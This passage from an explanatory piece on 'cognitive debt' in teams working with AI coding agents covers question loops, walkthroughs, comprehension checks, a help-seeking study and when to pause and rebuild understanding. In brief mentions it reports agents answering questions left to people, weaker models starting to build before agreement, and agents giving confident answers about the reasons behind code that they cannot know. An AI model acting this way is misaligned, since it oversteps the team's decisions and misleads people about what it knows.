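Fowler had to keep reminding the model to ask only one question at a time. Matt Pocock's *The /grilling Skill* offers a ready-made version that asks several unrelated questions per round by default but can be set to ask one at a time. It also recommends an answer to each question, which a team should hide until everyone has written their own. Pocock warns that the agent sometimes answers questions it should leave to people, and that weaker models may start building before anyone has agreed. AI Hero, the site that publishes the skill, reports that sessions often last about 45 minutes. Both Pocock and AI Hero are promoting their own tool. Lindley and colleagues observed a loop expose a hidden disagreement among scientists, but nobody tested what the scientists remembered later.

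In a walkthrough, Ben would explain to Ana and Chen how the code determines whether a same-day rebooking counts as missed, running the code as he goes. They would correct him only when he was wrong, and someone would write down every "I don't know". Ben would learn more this way than by listening to Ana, and she would find out what her notes failed to convey. Naur's compiler case gives some support for this, because the second group's misunderstandings were discovered only when they showed their plans to the original programmers.

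*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a tool for written walkthroughs. People choose the goals, decisions, code and tests that matter, link them on a map, and write a guided route through them. An AI looks for outdated entries and for recent work that nobody has recorded, which it asks the author to explain. It writes an explanation itself only on request. This work is easy to skip. In one evening with an AI, Storey herself made more than 20 commits and recorded none of them on the map. The next day, the tool's top-ranked item was a design decision that contradicted an older record, so a new colleague reading the map would have learned the opposite of what the code did. Storey wrote the new entry some days later. She found writing it tedious, but it helped her when she returned to the project after several weeks. She has not yet tested whether tours help anyone else.

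One practitioner suggests a review every quarter. The team lists the files that change most often, notes which ones an AI wrote, and tests whether two people can explain each one. Ana's team could do this for five files in about three working hours. It should also hold a short review whenever something breaks, while people still remember what they expected to happen.

A limit on the size of changes can be simple. One practitioner's rule is never to generate more than they can review in a sitting. With such a limit, Chen would submit the fix for the two clinics' dates separately from the second year of records. The team still needs walkthroughs, because the limit doesn't help people see how the small changes fit together.

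For a *comprehension check*, the developer who made a change closes the agent session, then explains what the change does, how it could fail and why they chose this approach. Some developers have an agent ask the questions and block the change until they can answer, but a person still has to ask about reasons that aren't in the files, as with Ana's self-test. Tavantzis and colleagues advise treating a poor answer as a gap to close before merging, not as grounds for rejecting the change. They also advise against linking scores to individual performance, which could discourage people from admitting what they don't know. The team still depends on Chen if nobody else can pass the check.

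### Asking an AI instead of a colleague

Team members also maintain their understanding by asking each other for help, and AI may make them less inclined to do so. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (November 2026), Chow, Deng and colleagues asked 248 US office workers to imagine situations at work. Each participant read about ten tasks, most of them done with AI and one or two without, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a help-seeking score and analysed 2,444 sets of ratings.

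| Task | Change in help-seeking score with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on a piece of work | −0.26 |
| Seeking reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Looking up information | −0.12 (could be chance) |
| All tasks | −0.24 |

It made no significant difference whether the AI only assisted or did the task itself, or whether it had access to company documents. But scores were 0.31 points higher when colleagues could see the exchange with the AI in a shared workspace than when the exchange was private. Since the study used private and shared scenarios about equally often, scores were roughly 0.4 points lower for private use than for work without AI, and about 0.1 points lower for shared use.

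Participants said a shared workspace would save them from explaining everything from the start and let colleagues see that they had already tried. But Chow and colleagues warn that sharing may shift work onto the helper. If Chen tags Ana in an 80-message conversation, Ana has to find the question herself, when Chen could have written a two-line request with a link in a minute.

The study measured only what people said they would do. Nobody in it asked a real colleague for anything, and people with a deadline may act differently from how they expect. The researchers recruited only people who used AI regularly and didn't distrust it, so others may respond differently. The differences are modest on a five-point scale, and asking colleagues less often can be good if it spares them routine questions. For Ana's team, asking each other less would matter mainly for questions about why something was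 done. Ben can check an agent's answer about how the code treats late cancellations, but if he asks it about last winter instead of asking Ana, she won't find out that he didn't know the reason.

### Letting an AI explain the system

There is a good case for using AI to reduce cognitive debt. An agent can read the code and explain any part of it, at whatever level a person needs and as often as they like. Osmani thinks this restores understanding more easily than most engineers expect. But an agent can't always recover the reasons behind the code. It can't tell whether an unexplained delay of 300 milliseconds came from a test, a design decision or a number that someone typed once, yet it may still give a confident answer.

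Storey warns against automating understanding. If an agent writes the explanations as well as the code, a team can have complete documentation that nobody has thought through, which makes its debt harder to detect. Storey and Osmani disagree less than it first seems, because Storey does use AI to audit records and Osmani wants people to supply the reasons. It is unclear whether reading a generated explanation teaches people as much as writing their own. Storey plans to compare explanations written by people, by AI and by both together.

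Until someone has results, a team can test an explanation of code by asking a reader to use the explanation to predict what the code will do with a made-up record. The team can then run the code to check the prediction.

Shared conventions may also reduce the amount of explanation a team needs. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers at work and found that their understanding of code depended more on whether they had written it or it followed a shared team convention than on their seniority. Ana's team could require every script to begin by printing the number of appointments per clinic and month. All three would then know where to look first in code they had never read.

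### When to stop and rebuild

No team can do all this before every change. Lindley and colleagues' idea of consequential moments suggests asking how much depends on the next action, how uncertain its basis is, and how hard it would be to undo. For Ana's team in September, the answers might be:

| Next action | What depends on it | Uncertainty | Undoing it | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
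| Recolour the charts | Nothing | Irrelevant | Takes seconds | Continue |
| Send the clinics the 9% | Managers will read it, but have no decision to make yet | High | A correction the next day | Mark it provisional |
| Delete the old booking files | Every later check | Low | Impossible | Make a backup, then continue |
| Clinics stop phoning patients because the texts work | Appointments at 14 clinics | High | Takes weeks, because staff move to other jobs | Stop and rebuild |

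For the booking files, making the action reversible takes less work than rebuilding anyone's understanding. For the phone calls, a rough calculation can help the team decide whether to stop and rebuild. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the estimate is badly wrong, and that acting on a wrong estimate would waste 300 of the clinics' working hours. If rebuilding would catch half of such errors, it would save 0.2 × 300 × 0.5 = 30 hours on average. It would take three people three hours each, or 9 hours in total, so they should stop and do it. If a mistake would waste only 5 hours, as it might with the provisional figure, the expected saving is half an hour and a full rebuild isn't worthwhile. The calculation leaves out the harm to patients who miss care, which is a reason to stop sooner.

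The uncertainty is the hardest part to judge, because a team that has lost track may feel sure of itself. Ana and Ben should therefore each answer three questions about the estimate, separately and in writing. If they disagree, or neither can answer, they should treat the uncertainty as high. Nobody has tested this rule, and the figures in it are guesses, but writing them down lets the team debate them.

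Before the clinics decide about the phone calls, the three colleagues pause new agent sessions and spend 45 minutes on a question loop. Then Ben walks the others through Chen's latest change. He can't explain why the number of appointments fell by 6% when video appointments are only 1% of the total. They find that the code drops every appointment without a room number, and that one clinic didn't record rooms until after the texts began. Chen corrects the code, and Ana records what counts as a video appointment and why the team excludes them. They stop rebuilding their understanding once two of them can explain the new estimate without help, and they give the clinics a list of what they still don't know.
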